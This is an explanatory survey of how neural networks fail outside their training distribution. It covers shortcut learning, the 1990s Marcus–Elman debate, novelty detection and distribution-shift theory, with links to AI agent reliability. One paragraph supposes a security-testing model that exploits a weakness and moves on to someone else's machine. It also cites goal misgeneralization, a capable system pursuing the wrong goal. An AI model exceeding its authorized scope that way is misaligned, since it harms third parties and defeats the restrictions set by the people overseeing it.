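# How Neural Networks Fail Outside Their Training Distribution, and What This Means for the Reliability of AI Agents

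## What it means to leave the training distribution

Out-of-distribution generalization is a machine-learning system's ability to work on cases unlike the examples it was trained on. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings may be used on a noisy street, and a malware detector trained on last year's programs has to classify this year's. Neural networks, which underlie most current artificial intelligence, often do worse on such cases than on familiar ones. Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s over whether this weakness is inherent to the method or lessens with better training. The dispute matters more now that companies give language models tools, passwords and permission to act on real computer systems, including ones that attackers are trying to break into.

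### What training does, and what a test can show

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training needs examples, each of which pairs an input x (a photograph, say) with a right answer y (the label "cat"). The training program runs a small batch of inputs through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. It works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and takes up the next batch. After many rounds the average loss over the n training examples,

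(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

is small, where f is the network and L the loss. The procedure has no access to the task as people understand it. It has the examples, and any setting of the weights that makes this average small will do.

A network could reach a small average error by memorising its training examples, so developers hold back some examples and test the network on those. The *training distribution* is the range of cases the training examples came from, together with how often each case occurs. If the held-back examples came from the same distribution, the test score is a good estimate of accuracy on new cases from it. For example, with 10,000 test images and a score of 95%, the sampling error is under half a percentage point.

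That precision does not extend to data from any other source. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case. Suppose every picture stays exactly as common as before, but the labels swap, so that pictures once labeled "cat" are now labeled "dog" and vice versa. A classifier that was perfect before is now wrong about every picture, and inspecting the pictures alone could not reveal this. Any guarantee about a second source therefore requires an assumption about how it relates to the first, which the held-out test does not provide.

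Sara Beery, who works on recognising animals in images from fixed cameras, warned in a 2024 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that splitting data at random often overstates a model's accuracy, because images that share a place, a time or a context land on both sides of the split. Someone who plans to install new cameras learns more by testing the model on cameras whose images were all left out of training. The *OOD gap* is accuracy on cases like the training data minus accuracy on the shifted cases (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, which describes inputs or situations that the training distribution contains rarely or never). The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same measure for language models. A model that is equally bad everywhere has no gap, and a blurry new camera may produce a gap because its pictures are harder to classify, even for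 a model that has seen similar ones.

### Three ways the data can change

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of cases a model is used on. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the joint probability P(x, y) has changed, and the theory behind this classification was consolidated after 2000. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020), a study of malware detectors, gives a security example of each type.

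In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, programs might start calling certain operating-system functions more often, so the detector receives combinations of features that were rare in its training data.

In *label shift*, the mix of classes changes. For example, malware may become more or less common while each malicious file looks much as before. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. When half of all files are malicious, about 99% of its alarms are right. When only one file in a thousand is malicious, that falls to about 8%, and analysts will soon stop trusting the alarms.

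*Concept shift* is a change in the right answer for a given input. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family that looks identical to harmless apps in every feature the detector records. The correct label for those features used to be "harmless" but is now often "malicious", so even a detector that learned the old relation perfectly will make mistakes. The remedy is new labels or new features.

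Real shifts mix these types, and Barbero and colleagues warn that it can be extremely hard to tell how much error each one causes. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) makes the same point five years later, and notes that security researchers tend to call all of these shifts "concept drift". It also distinguishes two causes. Ordinary software updates change what harmless programs look like, while malware authors change their methods to escape detection.

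A distribution shift does not always cause harm. According to the section on distributional change in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the significance of a difference depends on which features changed and how robust the system is to the change. It is therefore important to find out which features a network relies on, and testing it on data from the same source as its training data may not reveal them.

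### A shortcut, worked through

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the network is meant to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that recognise cows well on grass but fail when the cow stands on a beach. The networks used grass to identify cows because it was a good predictor of "cow" in the training photographs.

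One example is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. In the test set, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021), each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

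Suppose one classifier uses only the background, and another uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time on any background.

| Test images whose background matches the bird | Background classifier | Bird classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 5%, link reversed | 5% | 90% |

When the link between background and label reverses, the background classifier has an OOD gap of 90 points and the bird classifier has none. But the background classifier scores higher on the test set that matches the training distribution, so a developer who selects by that score will choose the background classifier.

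Minimising average error during training also favours the background rule. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 14% of the training images. The background rule is right on about two-thirds of these (9.5% of all training images) and the bird rule on the rest (4.5%). The 240 mismatched images show that the background is unreliable, but they have little weight in an average over 4,795 images. Real networks usually blend many features, so their scores would fall somewhere between the two columns.

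Sometimes the training data contain no examples that separate the intended rule from other rules that fit. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could have classified these images by shape, position or the number of white pixels. It used position, so its accuracy fell to chance once position varied. Nothing in the training images marked shape as the intended rule, and testing on images from the same source could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

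### Skill, intended behaviour and detection

Users of such a system want to know more than its accuracy on shifted cases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for research on accidents in machine learning, says that when the data change, a system should often perform well and should be able to detect when it is performing badly. Its example of failing the second requirement is a speech recogniser that does very poorly on noisy recordings but reports high confidence in its errors.

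*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways a system can fail outside its training distribution. It may stop doing anything sensible, or it may keep its abilities but use them to pursue the wrong goal, like a robot that still avoids every obstacle but goes to the wrong place.

Three questions arise when a system leaves its training distribution: does its skill carry over, does its intended behaviour carry over, and does it detect that the case is unfamiliar? The answers can differ. Suppose a company sets a model to look for weaknesses in one test server and nothing else, on a network unlike any in its training. The model may fail to find a weakness that is there, which is a failure of skill. Or it may find one, use it, and continue into a neighbouring machine that belongs to someone else, in which case its skill has carried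 over but it has not kept to the restriction. In either case, it may or may not stop to report that the network is unfamiliar.

Langosco and colleagues argue that a system that loses its skill in unfamiliar situations can only cause accidents through incompetence, whereas a capable system with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. This probably understates the harm incompetence can do, since a mistaken command can erase a database. But the distinction explains why a higher success rate on unfamiliar tasks is not reassuring by itself. Detecting unfamiliar cases helps with both failures, because the system can then hand those cases to a person. However, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also raises the concern that a safety check that is itself a trained model may fail silently on the same unfamiliar data.

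### Chance and worst-case shifts

Some shifts, such as snowfall or a manufacturer's change to a camera sensor, arise by chance, in the sense that nobody arranged them to make a model fail. Average accuracy under the new conditions is a fair summary of the damage they do. A *worst-case shift* is one that an adversary chooses in order to cause failure. In the version that Beery teaches, the attacker looks for a change δ to an input x, within some permitted size, that makes the loss L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible. Average accuracy is then of little use, since the attacker needs only one input that works.

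Suppose a detector catches 99.9% of the variants of a malicious program, and an attacker can easily produce new variants and test them against the detector. If each variant has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99% after 5,000. The attacker can then send the successful variant to everyone. An attacker who uses the detector's responses to choose each new variant may need far fewer attempts.

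A network's defences depend on which changes to its input the defenders anticipated. Beery points out that a network made to resist faint pixel noise would probably still be fooled by a conspicuous printed sticker designed to mislead it, because the sticker is not one of those changes.

### Agents and the situations they create

Even a system that only makes predictions can change the data it later receives. Dive into Deep Learning gives the hypothetical example of a lender whose model associates wearing Oxford shoes with repaying loans. Once the lender acts on this, applicants notice, and soon all of them wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy.

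With agents, this happens within a single task. An *agent* is a model that takes actions over many steps, for example by running commands, using tools or browsing. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state of a language-model agent as the whole history so far: the task, each action the agent has taken, and each response from its surroundings. The agent uses this history to choose its next action. By the fortieth step, much of its input is a record of its own earlier actions, including any mistakes.

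The risk is clearest when an agent learns by copying an expert. A good expert seldom makes mistakes such as editing the wrong file, so the demonstrations seldom show how to recover from them. Suppose the agent errs on 1% of steps in familiar situations and, at worst, gets every step after the first error wrong. A 10-step task then contains about 0.5 wrong steps on average and a 20-step task about 2, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. Li and colleagues cite the general result that, in the worst case, error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

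Agents often recover, so this is an upper bound, but the drift can be measured. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied two models that had learned to fix software bugs by imitating a stronger model. They ran all three models repeatedly on ten problems, converted each run's history into a list of numbers, and compared the imitators with the stronger model turn by turn. The distance between them fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and kept rising after that.

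Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for outcomes, reduces this mismatch because the agent trains on situations its own actions produced. However, it still trains only on situations its practice environments can generate.

### When the training data are much of the internet

All of these definitions require knowing what the training distribution was, which is hard even for modest collections of data. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Madan (2024) recalls an adviser asking how anyone could describe the distribution of all possible images of dogs. For a language model trained on a large part of the internet, almost any request resembles something in the training data, and the developer may not have published what the data contained. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, calls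 the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data ill-defined under such conditions.

A language model also has more than one training distribution. Developers first train it to predict text, then on examples of instructions with good responses, and often again on human preferences between answers. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines unfamiliarity separately for each stage. A programming request in an odd format may be ordinary for the first stage and improbable for the second. If the model then fails, it has the knowledge but has not followed the instruction, which requires a different fix than missing knowledge would. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that for language models the goals and the form of the interaction can shift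 as well as the inputs.

One way to know whether an input is new to a model is to train the model on data with known contents. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a language model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so a misspelt word is almost certainly new to it. Nobody can be that sure about a typo, or most other inputs, with a commercial model, and much of the later argument over language models and reasoning depends on whether a given test problem was really unfamiliar.

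## 1986–1999: the first tests of networks outside their training examples

The networks of the late 1980s and 1990s were small enough that researchers could list every training example and know exactly which inputs were new. Many of the early tests came from psychology. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to learn English past tenses from examples, and argued that children might also manage without an explicit rule for adding "-ed". Prasada and Pinker later tested this model on invented verbs. The psychologist Gary Marcus recounts in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) that it gave "freezled" as the past tense of "frilg" and "imin" for "smeeb".

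*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) made the best-known objection to such models. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. We would expect this if thoughts, like sentences, are built from reusable parts. It would be a mystery if people learned a language the way a tourist learns a phrase book, where any line can be learned without the rest. They argued that a network may contain a node for one of the two thoughts and none for the other. Its designer can add the missing node, but then the systematicity comes from the designer and the theory has not explained it.

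This argument is about how networks represent thoughts and doesn't settle what they learn. Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, points out that one change of weights can improve many responses at once. So networks do generalise, and the important question is whether they generalise to the same cases that people do.

### What Marcus meant by "training space"

Marcus took up that question, and accepted that a network with the right weights can represent the rules people use, but claimed that training would not find those weights. Suppose each input is a list of features, each 0 or 1. The *training space* contains every input in which each feature has a value it took somewhere in training. If the training inputs are 101 and 011, then 111 is inside the training space, because each position held a 1 in some example. The input 110 is outside, because the last position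 never held a 0.

"Outside the training space" is a stricter condition than "out-of-distribution". An image of a waterbird on a land background is rare in training, but it is still inside the training space because the bird and the background each appear in other training images. Marcus left open how well networks handle such combinations.

A learner must generalize outside its training examples to learn a rule that holds for every member of a class and gives a different output for each input. Copying is the simplest example, and forming the past tense "outgorbacheved" from "outgorbachev" is another. Since every new input needs a new output, the learner cannot succeed by remembering old answers or by sorting the new input into a familiar category.

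Prominent models of the time could not do this. Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network of 1986 learned 100 of 104 facts about who was related to whom, then got three of the remaining four right in one run and all four in another. But each person had a separate input node, so adding a new relative required a node that had not been trained. McClelland's model of how children judge a balance beam had a separate node for each number of weights, up to five, so what it learned about five weights would not apply to six.

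### How a network turns 1111 into 1110

*Relations between Variables*, a chapter of a later book by Marcus, contains a small version of the test. People see that 1010 goes to 1010, 0100 to 0100, 1110 to 1110 and 0000 to 0000, and then guess what 1111 goes to. They answer 1111, and few if any choose 1110, which fits the examples just as well because the last digit was 0 in all of them.

Marcus ran the experiment on networks with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units. A network trained on all 1,024 ten-digit binary numbers copied them correctly. A network trained only on the even numbers, whose last digit is always 0, copied 1111111111 as 1111111110. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, or the number of hidden units or layers did not help. A test on held-back even numbers could not have revealed the problem, since their last digit is also 0.

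The cause lies in back-propagation, the standard procedure for adjusting weights. The change in the weight from a unit a to an output unit j is

change = learning rate × error signal of j × activity of a,

where the error signal is (target − output) × output × (1 − output). Take the four-digit version, with the inputs connected directly to the outputs.

The fourth input is 0 in every training example. The updates to its outgoing weights are multiplied by its value, so those weights keep their random starting values throughout training.

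The fourth output has a target of 0 in every example, so its error signal is always negative. Suppose it gives 0.6 for the input 1110, and the learning rate is 0.5. The error signal is (0 − 0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.144, so the weights from the three active inputs each fall by 0.072. The unit's bias, a constant added to its total input, falls by the same amount. The weight from the fourth input does not change. Over many examples, these changes push the fourth output towards 0 for every input.

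Suppose training ends with weights of −1 from each of the first three inputs, a bias of −4, and a weight from the fourth input still at its starting value of 0.3. For 1110 the unit's total input z is −7, and its response, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is 0.0009. For 1111 the total is −6.7 and the response is 0.0012. Turning on the fourth digit makes almost no difference, so the network outputs 1110 for 1111.

The other three outputs have learned to copy their digits, but this does not help the fourth, because the update for the weights into one output unit contains no term for the targets or weights of any other. Adding hidden units does not solve the problem either. The weights from the fourth input to the hidden units also stay at their starting values, and the fourth output's target is still always 0. Hidden units do let the outputs affect one another indirectly, because training on each output changes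 the hidden units' weights, and this explains some of the generalisation that networks achieve.

### Does more experience help?

People bring far more experience to such a task than these networks had. Marcus therefore trained a network to copy all the ten-digit numbers, odd and even, before teaching it to reverse strings using only even numbers. It still failed to reverse odd numbers. The tenth input had been active during copying, but never while the network was learning to reverse. People who see that WXH becomes HXW and HKX becomes XKH can easily turn SOC into COS.

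Marcus found the same weakness in a simple recurrent network, a design by Jeff Elman. This network reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word, using a copy of its previous hidden activity as memory. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", the network received "a blicket is a". Depending on the random starting weights, it predicted "rose" or "tulip", or no word strongly, instead of "blicket". Further sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket" made no difference.

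Sometimes a network generalized correctly but stopped doing so after further training. Marcus trained one on "John loves Mary", "John loves Susan" and the same sentences about Bill. After "John blickets", it predicted both Mary and Susan, each with an activation of about 0.70. He then trained it on "John blickets Susan" alone, and its prediction of Mary weakened. Hearing that sentence would hardly make a person less willing to accept "John blickets Mary". The output units for Mary and Susan had responded alike because they had received similar training, and their responses diverged once that training differed.

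### Elman's reply

In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), Elman objected that "outside the training space" could mean two different things. It usually means that the network has not seen the input before, but Marcus meant that the input has a feature the network has never experienced. Elman thought failure in that case was harmless and even appropriate. He compared this to cats that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes and fail to develop neurons that respond to them, and to Japanese speakers who have difficulty telling "r" from "l". He added that an infant in an experiment has had plenty of experience elsewhere with the features of the stimuli, whereas a network's experience is usually limited to the simulation.

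Elman had a positive result for the usual meaning. The network learned from 1,000 sentences of a small artificial language in which "boy" appeared as a subject but never as a direct object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, the network gave "boy" little weight as a continuation of "the girl talks to". By 10,000 steps, it predicted "boy" as an acceptable next word. "Boy" shared many other contexts with "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", so it had come to produce similar hidden activity, and what the network had learned about those words now applied to "boy" too.

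With much more training on data with the same gap, the network stopped predicting "boy" in that position. Elman considered this reasonable, because a common word that never appears in some position may be absent for a reason. For example, one can say "she melted the ice" but not "she disappeared the ice". Still, whether this network generalised correctly depended on when training stopped.

Elman also trained 22 networks for the same number of steps on sets of between 20 and 5,000 sentences. The networks trained on larger sets predicted grammatical continuations better, even though they saw each sentence fewer times. Predictions involving six words that occurred equally often in every set also improved, apparently because the networks had learned more about similar words. This is early evidence that varied training data helps a network compensate for gaps in that data.

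The "boy" experiment shows that such networks can do more than repeat what they have seen, but it does not answer Marcus's argument. "Boy" had been an input in training, and almost certainly a correct prediction in other positions, so the test was inside the training space by Marcus's definition. It also required only that the network treat "boy" like other human nouns, whereas "a blicket is a" has one correct continuation, "blicket". The comparison with cats suits the copying experiment but not string reversal, where the network had already worked with the tenth digit and still failed.

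### What infants can do, and what it proves

Marcus and three colleagues next looked for the same ability in infants, in a 1999 study that *Relations between Variables* summarises. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to three-syllable sequences with either an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", or an ABB pattern. They then heard sequences made entirely of new syllables, and looked longer at a flashing light beside the loudspeaker when the pattern was unfamiliar, for example at "wo fe fe" after ABA training. The researchers took this as evidence that infants learn rules about placeholders, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

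Defenders of neural networks replied in the same year that the result did not show what mechanism produced it. Both sides agreed that these networks generalise only where a new case activates some of the same units as old ones. But this overlap can arise in the internal representations a network learns, even when it is absent from the sounds themselves, and the infants could have learned such representations from the months of speech they had heard before the experiment.

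If an infant's hearing registers whether each syllable matches the one before it, an AAB sequence becomes "same, different" and an ABB sequence becomes "different, same", whatever the syllables are. Ordinary statistical learning can then tell the two patterns apart. Loudness might work too. A training sequence that goes from very loud to loud and a test sequence that goes from medium to soft both become "louder, softer" if the ear codes each sound relative to its neighbours. Infants might also keep learning during the test, and come to represent the new syllables with the units they used for the old ones.

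I think these replies show that the infants' success doesn't prove they learned rules. They are much weaker against the 1998 argument, because most of them change how the problem is encoded. A detector for "same" and "different" provides the relation that the copying network failed to learn. Anyone defending these replies still has to explain how a network acquires such a detector and why it works for new sounds. There was some evidence that this is possible, because one simulation from the period learned to detect repetition in a way that carried over to new syllables.

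### When the encoding changes

The copying failure disappears if a single input unit encodes the whole number x and a single output unit returns w × x. The target is x, so the error is x − wx and the weight changes by learning rate × (1 − w) × x². With a small learning rate, every example other than 0 moves w towards 1. After training on 10, 4 and 14 (1010, 0100 and 1110 in binary), the network returns 15 for 15, or 1111 for 1111. The examples are the same, and only the encoding and the output unit's response have changed.

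However, according to *Relations between Variables*, such a network can learn only linear rules, so it could not learn which telephone number belongs to which name. Marcus also regarded it as a copy instruction built out of network parts, and said much the same of a design that passes the digits one at a time through a single tiny network. This is a fair answer to psychologists who wanted to do without rules. Engineers have no reason to mind a built-in rule, but they have to know in advance which rule matters and choose the encoding to suit it.

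Another option is to represent each word by features that it shares with other words, such as its letters, so that "blicket" contains no new features. Marcus objected that such codes become ambiguous when several answers are right at once. Suppose units 1 and 2 represent Arthur, 3 and 4 Victoria, 1 and 3 Penny, and 2 and 4 Mike. A network that answers "Arthur and Victoria" turns on all four units, but it would turn on the same four to answer "Penny and Mike". This ambiguity is a problem for a model that has to list every possible next word, but not for completing "a blicket is a", where only one word is right.

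Similar codes might also come from earlier learning. Phillips considers a network that has learned to name colours and then learns that if John painted the chair red, the chair is red. The network can extend this inference to "green" because the code for "green" is similar to that for "red". But people can also make the inference when John paints the chair "mango", or "aka", a Japanese word for red that they may never have heard. For "aka" one can fall back on familiar letters, but earlier learning would have grouped "mango" with fruits rather than colours, which would hinder the inference.

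### Hadley's assessment

Hadley (2001), in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*, agreed with Marcus that training a standard network does not explain the human successes, but rejected much of Marcus's argument. English speakers have met every letter and sound in "blicket" many times. Hadley therefore saw no reason to think that they were leaving their training space, unless Marcus could show that people use a separate unit for each word.

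Hadley's own argument rests on how quickly people pick up a new pattern. Given "Rose biffle biffle zarple zarple rose" and "Frog biffle biffle zarple zarple frog", people can complete a sentence that begins "Blicket biffle" within seconds. They cannot have practised the pattern, because it does not occur in English. Hadley held that useful changes to synapses take hours or days, and concluded that people must be combining skills they already have. Hadley made the same point about a task that Phillips had described as too hard for networks. In this task, shape A predicts B, B predicts C and C predicts A, and people who see one pair from a new set of shapes can work out the other two pairs. But the experimenters had told them which three shapes to expect, so they could reason by analogy and elimination, skills that the networks in the comparison had never had a chance to learn.

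Hadley proposed a different challenge, in which a single network without built-in symbols or separate modules should solve such problems as a side effect of earlier training on other things. This is a better test than the original because the people and networks being compared have both already learned other things. Language models now complete many invented patterns from a few examples with their weights fixed, which is close to the behaviour Hadley asked for. Whether they do so by manipulating symbols internally is a separate dispute, and Marcus has continued to argue that they generalise unreliably.

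### Engineers learn to flag unfamiliar inputs

Engineers had a more immediate need to know when to distrust a network's output. This can be much easier than getting the output right. In the copying experiment, a program that only recorded which digits had ever been 1 in training would have flagged every odd number, even though it could not have copied any of them.

Bishop (1994) worked on this problem for industrial uses in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Companies hesitated to rely on neural networks because nobody could show that they would stay reliable in routine operation. Even large errors add little to the average loss in regions with few training examples, so the network's output there can be almost anything. Bishop proposed estimating the density of the training inputs and treating an input from a sparse region as novel.

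One common way to estimate density is to place a bell curve on each training input and average the curves. Suppose a sensor gave readings of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in training, and each curve has a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimated density is about 1.4 at a new reading of 1.3 and 0.008 at a new reading of 2.0. If the threshold is between these two densities, the system accepts the network's output for the reading of 1.3 and raises an alarm for the reading of 2.0.

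Bishop demonstrated the procedure on a network for monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry several fluids at once, and examined how the novelty of an input related to the reliability of the network's output. The method needs no examples of failure, which is an advantage when failures are rare or expensive. But it uses only the inputs, so it cannot detect a concept shift.

Someone also has to choose the threshold. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, tried to make this choice less arbitrary. Their system modelled "normal" data as a mixture of bell curves and added curves during training. After training, the system used the same threshold it had used during training to flag novel data. They applied it to medical recordings, where the novel events were epileptic seizures.

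Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, from the early 1990s, described a different signal, used in a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. A small network steered the vehicle from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. It learned from several hundred images, recorded in about three minutes while a person drove. Pomerleau added a second set of outputs and trained the network to reproduce the camera image as well as steer. The network had far fewer hidden units than pixels, so it could not store every detail. Its hidden units came to encode features common in training, such as the edges of the road, so the network would reproduce an unfamiliar scene poorly.

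The reliability score was the correlation between the actual image I and the reconstruction R,

ρ = (mean of I × R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I × σ_R),

where the first mean is over the pixel-by-pixel products and σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values. Unlike a plain distance between the images, this score does not suffer when one is merely brighter or has more contrast.

Pomerleau tested the score on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path, passed a fork and became a two-lane street. The reconstruction error, 1 − ρ, had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error, which Pomerleau measured against a person's steering at the same points. The correlation is strong, but the stretch contained one large change of scene, and any measure that rose there would have correlated fairly well with the steering error. The result is weaker evidence that the score could pick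 out errors on ordinary, familiar road.

The system drove faster when reconstruction was good, and it took a sudden rise in reconstruction error near a mapped intersection as a sign that the vehicle had reached it. It also ran several networks side by side, each trained on a different type of road, and let the one with the best reconstruction steer. In this way the vehicle drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Because the score did not depend on comparing networks, it could also show that none of them suited the current road.

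Pomerleau thought the method worked because the network had few hidden units and was trained on a narrow range of situations, which together kept it from reconstructing arbitrary scenes. A larger network with more varied training might reconstruct an unfamiliar road accurately and still steer off it.

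## 2000–2019: the theory of distribution shift, and security detectors facing new attacks

The novelty detectors of the 1990s could flag unfamiliar inputs, but they did not estimate how often a model would be wrong on data from a new source. After 2000, statisticians worked out which guarantees about that error are possible and what assumptions each requires. Meanwhile, security researchers kept publishing learned detectors that had excellent scores but that few organisations used, and some researchers investigated why.

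### Reweighting the training examples

Hidetoshi Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving Predictive Inference under Covariate Shift*, considered the case in which only the mix of inputs changes. The method gives each training example an importance,

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x),

where p_train(x) is the density of the input x in the training data (roughly, how common it is there) and p_use(x) is its density in the data the model will meet. Training then minimises the average of w(x) times the loss, so inputs that are more common in use than in training count for more.

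Suppose 80% of a speech recogniser's training recordings are quiet and 20% are noisy, but in use 20% will be quiet and 80% noisy. Each quiet training recording then has an importance of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each noisy one has an importance of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Suppose also that the recogniser is too simple to do well on both kinds, so training will produce one of two versions of it.

| | Error on quiet | Error on noisy | Plain average over training data | Weighted average |
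|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Version B | 12% | 15% | 12.6% | 14.4% |

Ordinary training picks version A, which will be wrong a quarter of the time in use, while weighted training picks B. The weighted average equals the error in use because p_train(x) × p_use(x)/p_train(x) is p_use(x). Developers can correct a held-out test score the same way.

The correction reduces the effective number of examples. A common rule of thumb estimates this number by squaring the sum of the importance weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. By that rule, 1,000 recordings in the mix above count as about 308. If only 10 of the 1,000 were noisy, each noisy recording would have a weight of 80, and the whole set would count as about 16.

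If none of the recordings is noisy, the formula divides by zero for the noisy cases. The weighted average then covers only the fifth of cases that are quiet, giving 0.2 × 5% = 1% for version A and 2.4% for version B. Training picks A again, and both figures are far below the true error rates. Marcus's copying network had the same problem, since reweighting even numbers could not have taught it how to copy odd ones.

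Shimodaira also found that, given enough data, weighting matters only when the model is too simple to be right on all inputs. A third version with errors of 5% on quiet recordings and 15% on noisy ones would have the lowest error under either average.

In practice nobody knows the two densities. Estimating them separately and then dividing works badly when inputs have many features, because a small error in a tiny denominator becomes a large error in the ratio. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) instead estimates the ratio directly from the two sets of inputs.

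### A ceiling on the error

Reweighting relies on the right answers staying the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped that assumption and asked how large the error could become. They call the training data the source and the new data the target. Apart from a term for sampling error, their result for any model h is

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ.

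An ordinary held-out test estimates the source error. The distance d compares only the source and target inputs, without their labels. Two models that the training method could produce may disagree more often on one set of inputs than on the other. The largest such difference in disagreement rate, over all pairs of models, is ½d. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one of these models can reach.

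Suppose a spam filter is wrong on 4% of existing users' mail, and a company wants to give it to a new user. Among all pairs of possible filters, the pair whose disagreement rate changes most disagrees on 10% of existing users' mail and 25% of the new user's mail, so ½d is 15 percentage points. The filter with the lowest combined error would be wrong on 2% of existing users' mail and 3% of the new user's, so λ is 5 points. The company's filter would then be wrong on at most 4 + 15 + 5 = 24% of the new user's mail.

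The 24% limit comes from comparing the actual filter with that best one. Whenever they disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 4 + 2 = 6% of the old mail. On the new mail, that rate can be at most 15 points higher, or 21%. The best filter is wrong on 3% of the new mail, so the actual filter is wrong on at most 21 + 3 = 24% of it, and possibly much less.

Researchers can estimate this distance without labels by training a classifier on a mix of inputs from both sources to tell which source each came from. The fewer mistakes it makes, the farther apart the sources are, and if it does no better than guessing, this kind of model cannot tell them apart. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews, where a model had to tell positive reviews of clothing from negative ones after training mostly on reviews of other products. Training on more distant products led to more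 errors.

The measure was useful for ranking sources but not for predicting the error. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate from tossing a coin. The sampling term is even larger. With about 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product and a classifier with 1,601 adjustable numbers, it is about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. The researchers left that term out of their comparison.

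The remaining term, λ, depends on the best filter's error on the new user's mail, so measuring it requires labelled mail from that user. Anyone with enough labels to measure it could train a filter on them directly instead of adapting the old one. For the reviews, Ben-David and colleagues assumed λ was negligible because words of praise are positive for any product. That assumption is plausible, but it comes from knowing the task, and unlabelled text could not have confirmed it.

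The assumption is wrong in the first section's example, where the labels for cats and dogs are swapped. The pictures do not change, so d is 0, and the old classifier's source error is also 0. These first two terms therefore do not reflect the change in labels. But any model that is right about a picture under the old labels is wrong about it under the new ones, so the two errors always add up to 100% and λ is 100%. Malware that copies the recorded features of harmless apps can have the same effect on part of the data, so an attacker can raise λ while keeping d small.

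A modest number of labelled target examples can be more useful than any amount of source data. For a problem about the size of the review task, the theory implies that it is best to ignore the source examples entirely once about 3,130 labelled target examples are available.

### The same objects in other people's photographs

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) measured the damage from distribution shift between collections of photographs that were all supposed to represent the same visual world. They first trained a classifier to tell which of 12 well-known collections an image came from, which is close to the distance test above. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Even when the images were cropped to show only cars, a classifier could tell five collections apart with 61% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. One collection had many racing cars,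 and another had many side views.

They then took six collections, trained a recogniser on each, and tested it on all six. They scored it by average precision, which is 100 when the recogniser ranks every image containing the object above every image without it. On average, the score for cars fell from 53.4 on the collection the recogniser was trained on to 27.5 on the others, and the score for people fell from 43.7 to 23.4. When the task was to draw a box around each car, the score fell proportionally less, from 72.4 to 44.8. Harder test images cannot explain these drops, because each collection's test images count equally in both averages.

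The size of the drop varied a great deal between recognisers. One trained on Caltech-101, a collection whose images mostly show a single object, scored 96.9 for cars on Caltech-101's own test images but averaged 26.7 on the other collections. One trained on the PASCAL collection fell only from 35.2 to 32.6, partly because PASCAL's own test images were hard. Recognisers trained on the other five collections averaged just 22.7 on them.

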